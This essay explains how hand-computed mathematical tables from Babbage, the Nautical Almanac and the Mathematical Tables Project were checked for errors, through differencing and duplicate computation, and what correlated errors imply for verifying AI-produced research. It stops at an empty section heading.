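# Checking hand-computed mathematical tables for errors, and what it suggests for AI-produced research

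## How mathematical tables were made by hand and where errors entered

A mathematical table lists values of a function that have been calculated in advance. From the seventeenth century to the middle of the twentieth, people used printed tables to multiply long numbers, find a ship's position or predict a planet's. People whose job title was "computer" calculated these tables by hand. Mary Croarken notes in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007) that the word came to mean a machine only in the late 1950s.

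A big table had a hundred thousand entries or more, and a wrong digit looks just like a right one. Table-makers therefore spent much of their effort finding errors, before and after printing, and left a fairly good record of which methods worked. That record has a new use now that AI systems produce research results faster than people can redo them.

### What a table contains

In 1827 Charles Babbage, the English mathematician better known for designing calculating machines, published the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 108,000. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a user could multiply two long numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and finding the number whose logarithm matched the sum.

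*Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987) reproduces a page that includes the entries below. Babbage left out the leading 4, which users supplied themselves. The two right-hand columns have been added to show what he rounded away.

| Number | Printed logarithm | Logarithm to ten places | True value minus entry, in units of the last printed digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 4.0000434 | 4.0000434273 | +0.27 |
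| 10,002 | 4.0000869 | 4.0000868502 | −0.50 |
| 10,003 | 4.0001303 | 4.0001302688 | −0.31 |
| 10,004 | 4.0001737 | 4.0001736831 | −0.17 |
| 10,005 | 4.0002171 | 4.0002170930 | −0.07 |

The number in the left-hand column is the argument, the value at which the table gives the function. The step from one argument to the next is the interval, here 1. Babbage gave seven decimal places, so the last-place unit, one unit in the final printed digit, is 0.0000001. A user who needed the logarithm of 10,002.5 took a value midway between the entries for 10,002 and 10,003. To help with this, Babbage printed the usual difference between neighbouring entries (434 last-place units at this point) at the side of the page.

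Nearly every logarithm has infinitely many decimals, so table-makers had to shorten it. They usually raised the last digit kept by one if the first digit dropped was 5 or more. For the logarithm of 10,002, this rule gives 4.0000869, which is too large by 0.498 of a unit in the last place. *Checking by Differences* (1950) explains that a rounding error is at most half a unit of the final decimal, so this entry is close to the limit. The paper uses the word "blunder" only for a true error, such as a printer swapping two digits so that the page reads 4.0000896, which is wrong by about 27.5 units.

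Rounding errors are unavoidable because a table prints a limited number of digits. The checks were meant to catch blunders, some of which are small. If Babbage had rounded the same logarithm down to 4.0000868, the entry would have been off by 0.502 of a unit in the last figure, barely more than the 0.498 of the correct entry, but it would still have counted as a blunder. Such cases can inflate a count of errors. Campbell-Kelly reports that when later table-makers had the last part of Babbage's table compared with a better one, they found 450 errors of one unit in the last figure and only two serious errors.

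### Who needed tables

Errors in tables were most dangerous for navigators. The difference between a ship's local time and the time at Greenwich gives its longitude, and a sailor could get Greenwich time from the moon. He measured the moon's angular distance from a star, then looked up the Greenwich time predicted for that distance. Calculating the predicted distances himself took over four hours. The *Nautical Almanac*, a British annual, listed them and cut the whole job to 30 minutes. It cost six shillings, when a watch accurate enough to keep Greenwich time at sea cost about £200. Croarken writes that a single wrong digit in the *Almanac* could, in the worst case, put a ship's calculated position off by 60 miles, which might be fatal near land in poor visibility.

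Astronomers used tables to make further tables. Dionysius Lardner, in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), counted at least ten tables needed to find the exact position of one fixed star, and 116 each for Jupiter and Saturn. Lardner was a popular lecturer, and his article championed Babbage's plan to calculate and print tables by machine. Much of what later writers repeat about bad tables comes from this article, including a total of more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, warns that Lardner dwelt on the scandal of errors to hold his lecture audiences and kept that emphasis in print. The individual cases where Lardner names the entry and the digits are more reliable than his general claims about how bad the tables were.

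Surveyors and engineers wanted tables they could carry. Babbage's table exists largely because Thomas Colby, who was about to begin the Ordnance Survey of Ireland, needed some 250 sets of accurate seven-figure tables for use in the field. One of the more reliable tables then available, Taylor's of 1792, filled two folio volumes weighing several pounds each. Tables let all these users reuse calculations that someone had already done, as *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) puts it, but the users also reused any mistakes in them.

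### The organisations that made them

Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, ran the *Nautical Almanac* from its first issue, for 1767. Up to 1811 he employed 35 computers, between four and nine at a time. They worked at home for piece rates, and a "comparer" checked their results against each other. A single value could require 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations.

In France, Gaspard de Prony directed the calculation of new logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the decimal system of measures. The work began in 1793, ended around the middle of 1796 and filled 17 large manuscript volumes, each in two copies, which were never published. Accounts differ widely on how many human computers worked on the tables. De Prony wrote of 60 or 80 in 1801 and of 150 to 200 in 1832. Lardner gave nearly a hundred, and Babbage, quoted in *Calculating Machines and numerical tables*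 (de Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016), gave 70 or 80 for the group that did the additions and subtractions. From the salary lists, Roegel (2011) concluded in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. His arithmetic supports the lower figure. Some 400,000 values, each calculated twice at 100 a day per person, come to 8,000 days of work, which 16 people could finish in 500 days.

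A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science published twelve volumes of tables between 1931 and 1952. It aimed more to organise earlier tables than to produce general new ones, according to Roegel (2017), *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*. In the same period, Leslie Comrie, a New Zealand astronomer who headed the Nautical Almanac Office from 1930 to 1936, brought commercial machines into table-making. Columbia University Computing History's *L.J. Comrie* describes him as a pioneer in using punched-card equipment, designed for business, to make astronomical and mathematical tables.

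The largest of these organisations was the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, which the US government set up in 1938 to give work to the unemployed. At its height it had about 450 staff, most of whom only did addition. NIST's *Prehistory*, a short history by the US standards institute, describes how those who did not understand negative numbers used black and red pencils. A sign on the wall told them to add black to black and red to red, and to hand any mixed sum to another group. NIST dates the Project's end to 1946, while Roegel says it ran in New York until 1948, five years after its parent relief agency shut down. Sources also disagree on the number of volumes. NIST counts 37, while NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* gives 28, which matches a numbered series of "main tables" that Roegel thinks may date only from after 1948.

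### One value from formula to page

The Project's 1941 table of natural logarithms (which use the constant e, about 2.718, in place of 10) shows how a single entry came about. Take the entry for 10,037, a prime number. Roegel gives the formula that the Project used for primes of this size:

ln n = ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/(3(2n² − 1)³) + …

The neighbours of 10,037 factor into small primes, 10,036 as 2 × 2 × 13 × 193 and 10,038 as 2 × 3 × 7 × 239. The computer looks up the logarithms of these factors in an existing table, adds them to get the logarithm of each neighbour, and averages the two results. The first correction term adds about 0.00000000496. The Project ignored the next term because it has no effect before the 26th decimal place. The worksheet value is 9.21403354381380030605 to 20 places, which rounds to 9.2140335438138003 at 16 places.

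Errors could enter first through the borrowed logarithms. The Project took these from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had calculated in the eighteenth century, and its staff found 13 wrong values there. One was the logarithm of 829. Uncorrected, that error would have passed in full to the logarithm of 14,922, which is 18 × 829, and at half its size to that of the neighbouring prime, 14,923. A wrong constant could do similar damage. The Project derived two further volumes, for arguments from 0 to 10, by subtracting 4 ln 10 from the same worksheet values. An error in that constant would have spoiled both volumes throughout, and an error in one worksheet value would have been printed twice.

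In the arithmetic that followed, each addition of 20-digit numbers gave the person calculating about twenty chances to forget a carried 1 or to carry one that did not exist. Lardner examined nineteen errors in Taylor's logarithms and attributed eighteen to carrying. He reckoned that these eighteen came from only twelve separate slips, six forgotten carries and six false ones, because a person who calculates each entry from the one before passes the mistake along. One forgotten carry, at the sine of 25° 5′ 4″, spoiled six entries in a row.

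A clerk usually then copied the results onto clean sheets for the printer, and could transpose two digits or skip a line. Babbage avoided this stage for his logarithms by having the printer work directly from an existing French table, Callet's of 1795, which he had marked up instead of recalculating the values.

The compositor, who set the page in metal type one digit at a time, could pick up the wrong piece or put the right one in the wrong place. Errors could also enter after the final proof, because the pads that inked the type sometimes pulled out loose digits. Lardner thought this had happened in Adriaan Vlacq's logarithms of 1628, where two successive entries end in 35875 and 10436 instead of 35475 and 10836. An 8 and a 4, one above the other, have changed places, presumably because a pressman put them back the wrong way round. Stereotype plates removed this risk, because the printer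 cast the whole page as a solid piece of metal and printed every later copy from it. The plate still reproduced any error already in the type.

Babbage was convinced that typesetting and printing caused far more errors than calculation did. Taylor's nineteen errors suggest the opposite, while Roegel believes that most or all of Wolfram's thirteen were misprints. The two lists need not conflict, because a proofreader who compares the page with the manuscript can catch a misprint but will miss a wrong sum already in the manuscript. In a carefully proofread table, the remaining errors will tend to be arithmetical, however many misprints it had at first.

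Corrections also introduced errors. Publishers issued errata, lists of known mistakes for owners to correct by hand, and these were copied and typeset in the same way as the tables. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed corrections to Taylor's tables. One of them gave the wrong angle, and the next year's correction gave another wrong angle.

No single check covers all of these stages, but a table-maker could apply the available ones in roughly the following order. The easiest needed only the finished column of figures: subtract each entry from the next, repeat the subtraction on the results, and look for a break in the pattern. Having two people calculate every value tested the arithmetic directly but took twice the labour. Table-makers could also check sums of entries and known relations between them without a full second calculation. If an older table of the same function existed, they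 could compare the new one with it, though both might derive from the same faulty source. Proofreading was meant to catch errors introduced in turning the manuscript into type and plates, and errata corrected errors that readers found afterwards. For AI-produced research, the corresponding questions are what repeating the work would reveal, given that different models may make the same mistake, and which results people can check without repeating the work.

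## Finding errors with a table of differences

Repeated subtraction, or differencing, works as a check because most functions worth tabulating change smoothly from one entry to the next, so a wrong entry stands out. J. C. P. Miller, who worked for Comrie's London firm, the Scientific Computing Service, remarked in *Checking by Differences—I* (1950) that differencing was probably the best-known check on a table, yet nobody seemed to have fully explained its details and pitfalls in print.

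### How a blunder spreads

Fourth powers are a convenient first example because every entry is exact.

| n | n⁴ | First differences | Second | Third | Fourth | Fourth, with 1,269 in place of 1,296 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 50 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 16 | 65 | 110 | 84 | 24 | −3 |
| 3 | 81 | 175 | 194 | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| 4 | 256 | 369 | 302 | 132 | 24 | −138 |
| 5 | 625 | 671 | 434 | 156 | 24 | 132 |
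| 6 | 1,296 | 1,105 | 590 | 180 | 24 | −3 |
| 7 | 2,401 | 1,695 | 770 | 204 | | |
| 8 | 4,096 | 2,465 | 974 | | | |
| 9 | 6,561 | 3,439 | | | | |
| 10 | 10,000 | | | | | |

Each difference stands on the row of the first entry it uses, so the 15 at the top is 16 − 1 and the 50 beside it is 65 − 15. The fourth differences are all 24. The first differences are (n + 1)⁴ − n⁴ = 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1, a polynomial of degree three with leading coefficient 4. Three more subtractions reduce the degree to zero and multiply the leading coefficient by 3, 2 and 1, which leaves 24. In the same way, any polynomial of degree k has constant kth differences, and all its higher differences are zero.

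For the last column, someone has swapped two digits of 1,296 and written 1,269, which is 27 too small. The first fourth difference does not use that entry and stays at 24. The other five differ from 24 by −27, +108, −162, +108 and −27, which are −27 times 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1.

These multipliers are the binomial coefficients with alternating signs. Suppose a blunder makes one entry too large by e. The first difference above that entry rises by e, and the one below it falls by e. The second differences then change by e, −2e, e, and the third by e, −3e, 3e, −e. The blunder changes p + 1 of the pth differences, with the largest changes in the middle. A checker can use this pattern to work out which entry is wrong and by how much. Here the middle change, −162, is six times the blunder.

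### Miller's example

The logarithm is not a polynomial, and table-makers round its values, so the differences never become exactly constant. Miller took a five-place table and supposed that someone had mistakenly entered log 19 as 1.27857. The differences below are in units of the last decimal place (0.00001).

| N | Logarithm | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
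| 16 | 1.20412 | +2,633 | −151 | −1 | +69 | −180 |
| 17 | 1.23045 | +2,482 | −152 | +68 | −111 | +182 |
| 18 | 1.25527 | +2,330 | −84 | −43 | +71 | −89 |
| 19 | 1.27857 | +2,246 | −127 | +28 | −18 | +14 |
| 20 | 1.30103 | +2,119 | −99 | +10 | −4 | |
| 21 | 1.32222 | +2,020 | −89 | +6 | | |
| 22 | 1.34242 | +1,931 | −83 | | | |
| 23 | 1.36173 | +1,848 | | | | |
| 24 | 1.38021 | | | | | |

The second differences already look odd, because they should rise steadily towards zero but instead go −152, −84, −127. In each column further to the right, the differences due to the logarithm itself get smaller and the effect of the error gets larger. In a correct table the fifth differences would be within a few units of zero, but here they are −180, +182 and −89.

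A single blunder e changes six successive fifth differences by e, −5e, 10e, −10e, 5e and −e. The two largest values must then be 10e and −10e, and the −89 must be 5e. Log 19 is the only entry that has those weights in those three differences, so the blunder is there. Any one of the three would give an estimate of its size. Miller preferred to add them up regardless of sign and divide by the sum of the coefficients, because this averages out some of the rounding. If C is the correction,

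(10 + 10 + 5) × C = 180 + 182 + 89 = 451, so C = 18.04.

The entry is too small, because 10e is negative. Adding 18 units to 1.27857 gives 1.27875, the correct logarithm. Miller then repeated the estimate with a seventh difference of 633. The largest coefficient for that order is 35, and 633 divided by 35 is 18.09. When two orders of difference give the same whole number, the checker can accept the estimate. The correction of 18 units also suggests how the mistake happened, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9. Here someone wrote 57 for 75.

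With the right logarithm, the fifth differences in the table would be 0, +2, +1 and −4. These small remainders come mainly from rounding, and they made the first estimate 18.04 instead of exactly 18. Miller considered leaving out the suspect entry and estimating it from its neighbours with Lagrange's interpolation formula. This looks more careful but gives the same answer, because the formula assumes that the corresponding difference is zero.

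### How rounding masks small blunders

A blunder of 18 units is easy to find. Smaller blunders are harder to find because rounding errors spread through the differences in the same way. Rounding disturbs even the constant differences of a polynomial. Miller gives the example of 10x(x − 1) at steps of 0.1, whose second differences should all be 0.2. After rounding to whole numbers, the second differences repeat the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

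Babbage's logarithms from 10,001 to 10,005 have first differences of 435, 434, 434 and 434, and second differences of −1, 0 and 0. If he had rounded the logarithm of 10,002 the wrong way, to 4.0000868, the second differences would have been +1, −1 and 0. Nobody could tell from the differences which rounding was right. Swapping the last two digits of the correct entry, to give 4.0000896, would produce second differences of −55, +27 and 0, which no checker would overlook.

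Rounding produces the largest differences when its errors alternate between +½ and −½ of a unit down the column. The first differences of these errors alternate between +1 and −1, the second between +2 and −2, and the size doubles with each further subtraction. Rounding can therefore contribute at most 2^(p−1) units to a pth difference. Where the function's own pth differences are negligible, a larger value proves that the table contains a blunder.

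The same reasoning gives the largest blunder that can go unnoticed. In an eighth difference the middle entry has a weight of 70, so a blunder of e units there shifts the difference by 70e. The weights of all nine entries, ignoring signs, add up to 256, which leaves 186 for the other eight. If each of those eight is off by half a unit in the direction that offsets the blunder, together they cancel 93 units of the shift, and the checker sees 70e − 93. This is within the limit of 128 if e is at most 221/70, or 3.16 units. For differences of order 2k, the largest isolated blunder that can go unnoticed is 4ᵏ divided by the middle binomial coefficient, minus ½.

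Rounding errors almost never combine to reach the theoretical limits. Comrie examined many tables and arrived at lower working limits, which rounding alone exceeds in about one difference out of 100. Miller recorded these limits beside the theoretical ones. The fourth column below follows from the binomial coefficients.

| Order of difference | Certain limit, 2^(p−1) | Comrie's practical limit | Change in the largest difference from a one-unit blunder | Largest isolated blunder that can escape the certain limit |
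|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 32 | 22 | 20 | 2.70 |
| 8 | 128 | 80 | 70 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 512 | 300 | 252 | 3.56 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 1,100 | 924 | 3.93 |

Theoretical results agreed quite well with Comrie's experience. Miller put the chance that rounding alone gives an eighth difference of 80 or more at 0.0099. In Amsterdam, van Wijngaarden and Scheen found a 1 per cent limit of 303 for tenth differences, compared with Comrie's 300. Arnold Lowan and Jack Laderman had already written a paper in 1939 on how errors are distributed in nth differences, which *On modified divided differences. II* (Blanch, 1954) cites.

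A blunder of one unit changes the fourth differences by up to 6, the sixth by up to 20 and the eighth by up to 70. These changes are at or just under Comrie's limits, so a checker will notice the blunder only if the neighbouring rounding errors happen to add to its effect. A blunder of two units has twice the effect, which will usually exceed the limit. Differencing the printed figures would therefore have missed many of the 450 one-unit errors that later table-makers found in part of Babbage's table, though it would have caught the two serious ones.

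### Choosing the order and keeping extra digits

Going by the last column of that table, a checker should use the lowest order of differences possible, but an order works only where the function's own differences of that order are negligible. Near 10,000, the second difference of Babbage's seven-place logarithms is about −0.04 of a unit, so second differences are enough. For the five-place logarithms near 19, the second difference is more than 100 units in size, so the checker has to go on to fifth differences.

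The checker has usually taken enough differences when the plus and minus signs in an undisturbed part of the column no longer follow a regular pattern. In Miller's five-place table of logarithms from 10 to 30, the differences shrink steadily up to about the fourth order, then become irregular and start to grow again, because each further subtraction enlarges the rounding errors. Further columns add work and slightly increase the size of blunder that can go unnoticed. The checker can stop sooner when a blunder is large. Miller reckoned that its position is clear once the largest disturbed difference is five or ten times the true one.

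Halving the interval between entries divides the pth differences by roughly 2ᵖ, so a closely spaced table needs only a few columns of differences. If the entries are too far apart, the differences may grow with each order, and the check fails.

Someone who still has the worksheets can do much better by differencing the values before rounding them for print. Computers normally carried one or more guard figures, which are digits beyond those to be published. With one guard figure, a blunder of 3.16 units in the longer number is only 0.316 of a printed unit. With two, a checker could use three times the certain limit for eighth differences and still catch every isolated blunder larger than 0.07 of a printed unit. The checker can then ignore marginal cases, because every blunder that needs correcting stands out. The clerk who rounds and copies the values can still make a mistake, so the copy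 needs differencing too.

A checker with only the printed table cannot do this. If one difference in 100 is doubtful, a table of 100,000 entries will produce about 1,000 cases to recalculate, which may be too much work for a difficult function. Miller advised using a higher limit, if necessary the certain one, and claiming no more than it supports. With eighth differences, for example, the checker could state that the table has no isolated last-figure error of 3.2 units or more.

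### Errors that leave the differences smooth

These limits apply to isolated blunders. The differences of a faulty table are the differences of the correct table plus the differences of the errors. If the errors follow a polynomial of degree lower than p, their pth differences are zero, and the table passes the test however large the errors are.

The simplest error that differencing misses is one that shifts every entry by the same amount, because the first subtraction cancels it. The Mathematical Tables Project checked its logarithms by differencing, but this would not have revealed a wrong value of 4 ln 10 in the two volumes that depended on it.

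Differencing can miss an error in a table that was itself built up from differences, as Babbage intended his engine to do. A table of fourth powers built this way starts with the first entry, 1, the starting differences 15, 50 and 60, and the constant fourth difference 24. The rest is addition. Suppose the starting third difference is 61 where it should be 60. The table begins correctly with 1, 16 and 81, but continues with 257, 629 and 1,306, and reaches 10,084 for the fourth power of 10. Its fourth differences are still all 24. Differencing such a table partly repeats the original calculation in reverse, so it can catch a slip in the additions but not a wrong starting figure. An independent calculation of the last entry would reveal the mistake.

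If a block of consecutive entries is too high by the same amount c, the first differences are wrong only where the block begins and ends. Differences taken entirely inside the block are normal. At each edge, the higher differences follow the binomial pattern of one order lower, so a long block disturbs the eighth differences by at most 35c, compared with 70c for a single blunder. A long block that is two units too high disturbs them by at most 70, which is under Comrie's limit of 80. The six consecutive wrong sines in Taylor's tables, which came from one forgotten carry, were probably a short block of this kind.

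Equal blunders in two adjacent entries also partly cancel. Together they change the sixth differences by 1, −5, 9, −5, −5, 9, −5 and 1 times the blunder, so the largest multiple is 9, compared with 20 for a single blunder. If both entries are two units too high, the largest disturbance is 18, which is below Comrie's limit of 22. Miller left coupled and systematic blunders for a second paper.

Alternating errors are the easiest to find because each round of subtraction doubles them. This helped Maskelyne's comparer. One person calculated the noon positions and another the midnight positions, and the comparer merged them into one sequence, so a constant disagreement between the two people would alternate down the column.

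Differences are less sensitive to errors near the ends of a table. The first entry appears in only one eighth difference, with a weight of 1, so a blunder there must be around 80 units to reach Comrie's limit. A table-maker can avoid this problem by calculating a few extra values beyond each end.

### The cotangents of the Opus Palatinum

The best-known error in an early trigonometric table seems smooth at first. It is in the *Opus Palatinum* (1596), which gave all six trigonometric functions to ten decimal places at intervals of 10 seconds of arc. Georg Joachim Rheticus began the work, and his disciple Valentinus Otho finished it more than twenty years after Rheticus died. According to Roegel's *A reconstruction of the tables of Pitiscus' Thesaurus mathematicus (1613)* (2011), the cotangents and cosecants were badly wrong at the beginning, and the error gradually shrank until it disappeared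 on the 86th page. The *Opus Palatinum* also included the differences between successive entries, according to Charles Hutton's tract *Trigonometrical Tables, &c*.

The book gives the cotangent of 10″ as 20626.4670574694, but the correct value is 20626.4806085492, so the last nine digits are wrong. The printed cosecant, 20626.4670327177, is smaller than the printed cotangent, which is impossible for any angle in the table. The two numbers were probably swapped.

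The errors came from the sines used in the calculation. A cosecant is 1 divided by the sine, and a cotangent is the cosine divided by the sine, so both involve dividing by a very small number when the angle is small. Roegel (2021) found that Rheticus or Otho had used the ten-place sines from the book itself. For an angle of 1′ they took the sine as 2908882, although Rheticus had already calculated a more precise table with the value 290888204563. The first line of the *Opus Palatinum* fits this account. To ten places the sine of 10″ is 0.0000484814, and 1 divided by this is 20626.4670575. Rounding has made the sine too large by about a third of a unit in its last place, which produces an error of 0.0136, or 136 million last-place units, in the cosecant.

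Whether the errors were smooth depends on the next few lines. If the whole column came from the same kind of division, its errors can be reconstructed.

| Angle | Sine × 10¹⁰ | Rounded sine | Resulting error in the cosecant, in millions of last-place units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10″ | 484,813.68 | 484,814 | −135.8 |
| 20″ | 969,627.36 | 969,627 | +38.4 |
| 30″ | 1,454,441.04 | 1,454,441 | +1.8 |
| 40″ | 1,939,254.71 | 1,939,255 | −7.7 |
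| 50″ | 2,424,068.38 | 2,424,068 | +6.5 |
| 60″ | 2,908,882.05 | 2,908,882 | +0.5 |

The greatest possible error shrinks steadily down the page, but the actual error depends on how each sine was rounded, so it varies irregularly and changes sign. These errors do not follow a low-degree polynomial, so they do not disappear from the differences.

Differencing would still have failed on the first lines, for another reason. The interval there is far too wide for so steep a function, with the cosecant dropping from about 20,626 at 10″ to 10,313 at 20″. Its first eighth difference is about 2,292, so an error of 0.01 would not show. The check would have worked at 1°, about a dozen pages in. The true sixth difference there is about a fifth of a last-place unit, while rounding the sine can make each cosecant wrong by up to 1,600 units. The sixth differences would typically have run into the tens of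 thousands, and Comrie's limit is 22. First differences alone would not have been enough, because at 1° they are about 1.6 billion units, and nobody reading down the column would notice irregularities of a few thousand.

Adriaan van Roomen, known as Romanus, found the error with the trigonometric identity sec a + tan a = tan(a/2 + 45°). With b = 90° − a, this becomes csc b + cot b = cot(b/2). The cosecant and cotangent of 20″, calculated from the rounded sine, add up to about 20626.488. This sum should equal the cotangent of 10″, but the table gives 20626.467. Romanus also worked out rules for how many extra decimals such a calculation needs.

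The French mathematician François Viète already understood this in 1579. To compute the cotangent of 1′, he used a sine with five more figures than the standard table gave, and Roegel shows that his result was off by only one unit in the last place.

Otho was too ill to make the corrections. Bartholomäus Pitiscus, a theologian, took over after Otho died in 1603, calculated the sines up to 7° to twenty decimals, and corrected the 86 pages for a reissue in 1607. The later pages probably kept smaller errors of the same kind, because at 7° dividing by a ten-place sine can still make a cosecant wrong by about 34 units in the last place.

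### Differencing by machine

Taking sixth differences of 1,000 entries requires almost 6,000 subtractions, and a slip in any of them produces its own alternating pattern. Office machines could do this work because it involves only adding and subtracting. Columbia University Computing History explains that the early punched-card machines could do nothing else, which is why Comrie used differences to calculate tables on them. He had done the same for years on hand-operated desk calculators.

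Comrie preferred unmodified commercial machines because he wanted other people to be able to use his methods. In 1928 he described how to construct tables with punched cards, but concluded that this would rarely be practical because the equipment was so expensive. Within four years, however, his office had punched half a million cards to calculate the moon's motion from 1935 to 2000. The machines added 20 or 30 figures a second, and he put the cost at under £1,500, compared with an estimated £6,000 by hand. In 1933 he reported that the National company had unintentionally manufactured a Babbage difference engine in the form of an ordinary accounting machine.

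Laderman and Abramowitz (1946), in *Application of Machines to Differencing of Tables*, recommended another office machine, a Sundstrand accounting machine that calculated and printed the first through eighth differences of 12-digit entries in one operation. For people with only ordinary machines, they mentioned a way to get the nth difference using binomial coefficients, without computing the lower differences first.

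Two punched-card methods appear in IBM's *Proceedings, Scientific Computation Forum, 1948* (1950). Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to find errors in a table of x tanh x, and used IBM's Type 602 Calculating Punch, with one card for each value. The machine predicted each value by adding the previous value and the previous first difference. The actual value minus this prediction was the second difference. The machine then recomputed the value from the differences and punched the result on the same card. An accounting machine compared the recomputed value with the original and printed an asterisk wherever they disagreed. The method handled about 1,500 values an hour, so a table of 100,000 entries would have taken about 67 hours.

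Comparing the recomputed values with the entries distinguished errors in the table from errors in the differencing. Miller had warned that the usual pattern can also appear when the table is right but someone sets the value wrongly on the machine. Verzuh's sample printout of fourth differences shows both kinds of error. The fourth entry is 7,076,799, but the neighbouring values imply 7,076,709. The fourth differences from the next line on are −358, +538, −357 and +86, close to 90 times −4, 6, −4 and 1. The recomputed value agrees with the entry, so the machine had worked correctly and the table was wrong. The eleventh entry, 7,498,199, fits its neighbours, but the recomputed value is 7,499,211, so the machine had probably made an error.

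Two lines further down, the table has another wrong value, six units too high. It is much harder to spot because its pattern overlaps the one from the machine's slip. The fourth differences there are +6,077, −4,070 and +1,047, whereas the slip alone would have given +6,072, −4,048 and +1,012.

Gertrude Blanch and Everett Yowell, of the US National Bureau of Standards, computed differences on the Type 405 accounting machine, partly because the calculating punch was sometimes in use for other work. Yowell had wired a control panel for the 405 in 1947, using a method of Comrie's. The machine kept the function in one counter and each of the six orders of difference in its own counter. It needed eight card cycles to update them all for each new value, so the operators put seven blank cards behind every card with a number on it. The blanks came out unmarked and could be reused. If the sixth differences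 were small, Blanch said, an error usually showed in their pattern, and the checker could pull out the faulty card.

Milton Abramowitz, also of the Bureau, estimated that this was about four times as fast as differencing on a National, Burroughs or Sundstrand machine, not counting the time spent punching the cards. He thought that having the cards for later calculations usually made up for that time.

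Differencing the cards did not test the page that readers would use. The Bureau typed tables from the cards on an automatic typewriter. Abramowitz reported that it had made one error in 35,000 ten-digit numbers, but he still wanted the typed manuscript tested and wished for a machine that could read it back onto cards. Wallace Eckert, who directed IBM's department of pure science, said the printing could be bad even when the plates were perfect. He thought that having people punch new cards from the published page was a comparatively cheap way to proofread it.

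## Computing every value twice

Differencing misses errors that change smoothly down a column, and it often misses blunders of a unit or two. A second person who computes the same values can catch both kinds of error, unless they make the same mistakes. Duplicate computation was the main check on both the *Nautical Almanac* and de Prony's tables, and in both projects two people sometimes agreed on a wrong figure.

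### Maskelyne's computers and comparers

Maskelyne set up his system soon after he arrived at Greenwich in March 1765. Within months he had settled the layout and content of the *Almanac*, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, and the data for 1767 were ready for the printer by the end of 1766.

According to Croarken's talk to the Computer Conservation Society, every new computer received a set of books and tables, along with written "computing rules" for each kind of calculation. When Maskelyne changed a rule, he wrote to each computer to explain it. The books were on loan, and in 1800 Maskelyne had to pay £10 to get a set back from a pawnshop after a computer named Philip Turner died owing rent.

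Maskelyne assigned two computers to each month of the *Almanac*. Each did all of that month's calculations at home, which took some people three or four weeks and others three or four months, and posted the handwritten tables to Greenwich. Maskelyne sent both sets to the comparer, who checked them against each other and wrote back with corrections wherever they differed. The comparer also calculated some typical values himself to guard against systematic errors.

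He needed to do this because the two computers had the same books and followed the same rules. If a rule was wrong, both would get the same wrong result, and the comparer would find nothing to correct. He could catch a faulty rule by computing a few values without using that rule, since it would affect nearly every entry. He was much less likely to catch a misprint in one line of a borrowed table, which would affect only the entries that used that line.

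### Noon and midnight

Maskelyne divided the work differently for the Moon's longitude and latitude. One computer calculated the Moon's position for noon each day, and the other, known as the "anti-computer", calculated it for midnight. The comparer merged the two sets into one series and took differences up to the sixth order. Once he was satisfied, he sent the series back to the computers, who interpolated the Moon's position for every three hours and calculated the lunar distances. He had to find any wrong position before sending the series back, because both computers would then use it and get the same wrong distances.

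This arrangement needed 60 calculations of the Moon's place for a 30-day month, instead of the 120 needed for full duplication. The merged series was also better suited to differencing than either half, because its interval was 12 hours instead of 24. If the midnight positions were always one unit too high, for example, the sixth differences would alternate between +32 and −32, well beyond Comrie's limit of 22.

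The comparer could still easily miss a single one-unit error, which he would have seen at once if both people had calculated the same position. Neither arrangement could catch a mistake that both people made in the same way, such as starting from a wrong longitude for the Moon. Giving the two people different positions did make cheating harder, because the anti-computer could not copy the other person's figures.

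Checking took up most of the wage bill. Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards* gives a computer's pay for the 1767 *Almanac* as £70. During the Napoleonic Wars, the Board of Longitude, which funded the work, raised the rate because of inflation to £225 for a computer and £250 for a comparer. At those rates, a year's tables would have cost £700 with two computers for every month, compared with £225 for a single unchecked set.

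### How much agreement proves

Suppose two people each calculate the same 10,000 entries, and each gets 1 in 100 wrong. Each makes about 100 errors. If the two people's errors are unconnected, the second person will go wrong on about 1 in 100 of the entries that the first got wrong. That leaves about one entry that is wrong in both sets:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If two people both get the same entry wrong, whoever compares their values will probably still notice, because the two wrong values are unlikely to match. A seven-figure entry can have one wrong digit in 63 ways. If all 63 are equally likely, two people who each get one digit wrong will write the same number only one time in 63.

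Many more wrong entries get through if the second person tends to repeat the first one's errors. If the second person repeats just 1 in 20 of the first one's 100 errors, five wrong entries get through. In the table below, each person's error rate stays at 1 per cent and only the share of errors repeated changes.

| Share of the first computer's errors that the second repeats | Entries on which they disagree | Wrong entries that pass |
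|---|---|---|
| Chance coincidences only | about 199 | almost none |
| 1 in 20 | about 190 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | about 100 | 50 |
| All | 0 | 100 |

The comparer sees only the disagreements. The second row has about nine fewer than the first, a difference he could hardly distinguish from ordinary variation. If the second computer repeats every error, he sees nothing to correct and all 100 errors reach the printer.

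Greater care by the two computers reduces chance coincidences more than repeated errors. If both cut their error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, chance coincidences become 100 times rarer, but repeated errors only ten times rarer. If the second computer repeats 1 in 20 of the first's errors, an average of half a wrong entry would still pass in a table of 10,000 entries, which is 50 times the number of chance coincidences.

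### Keech and Robbins

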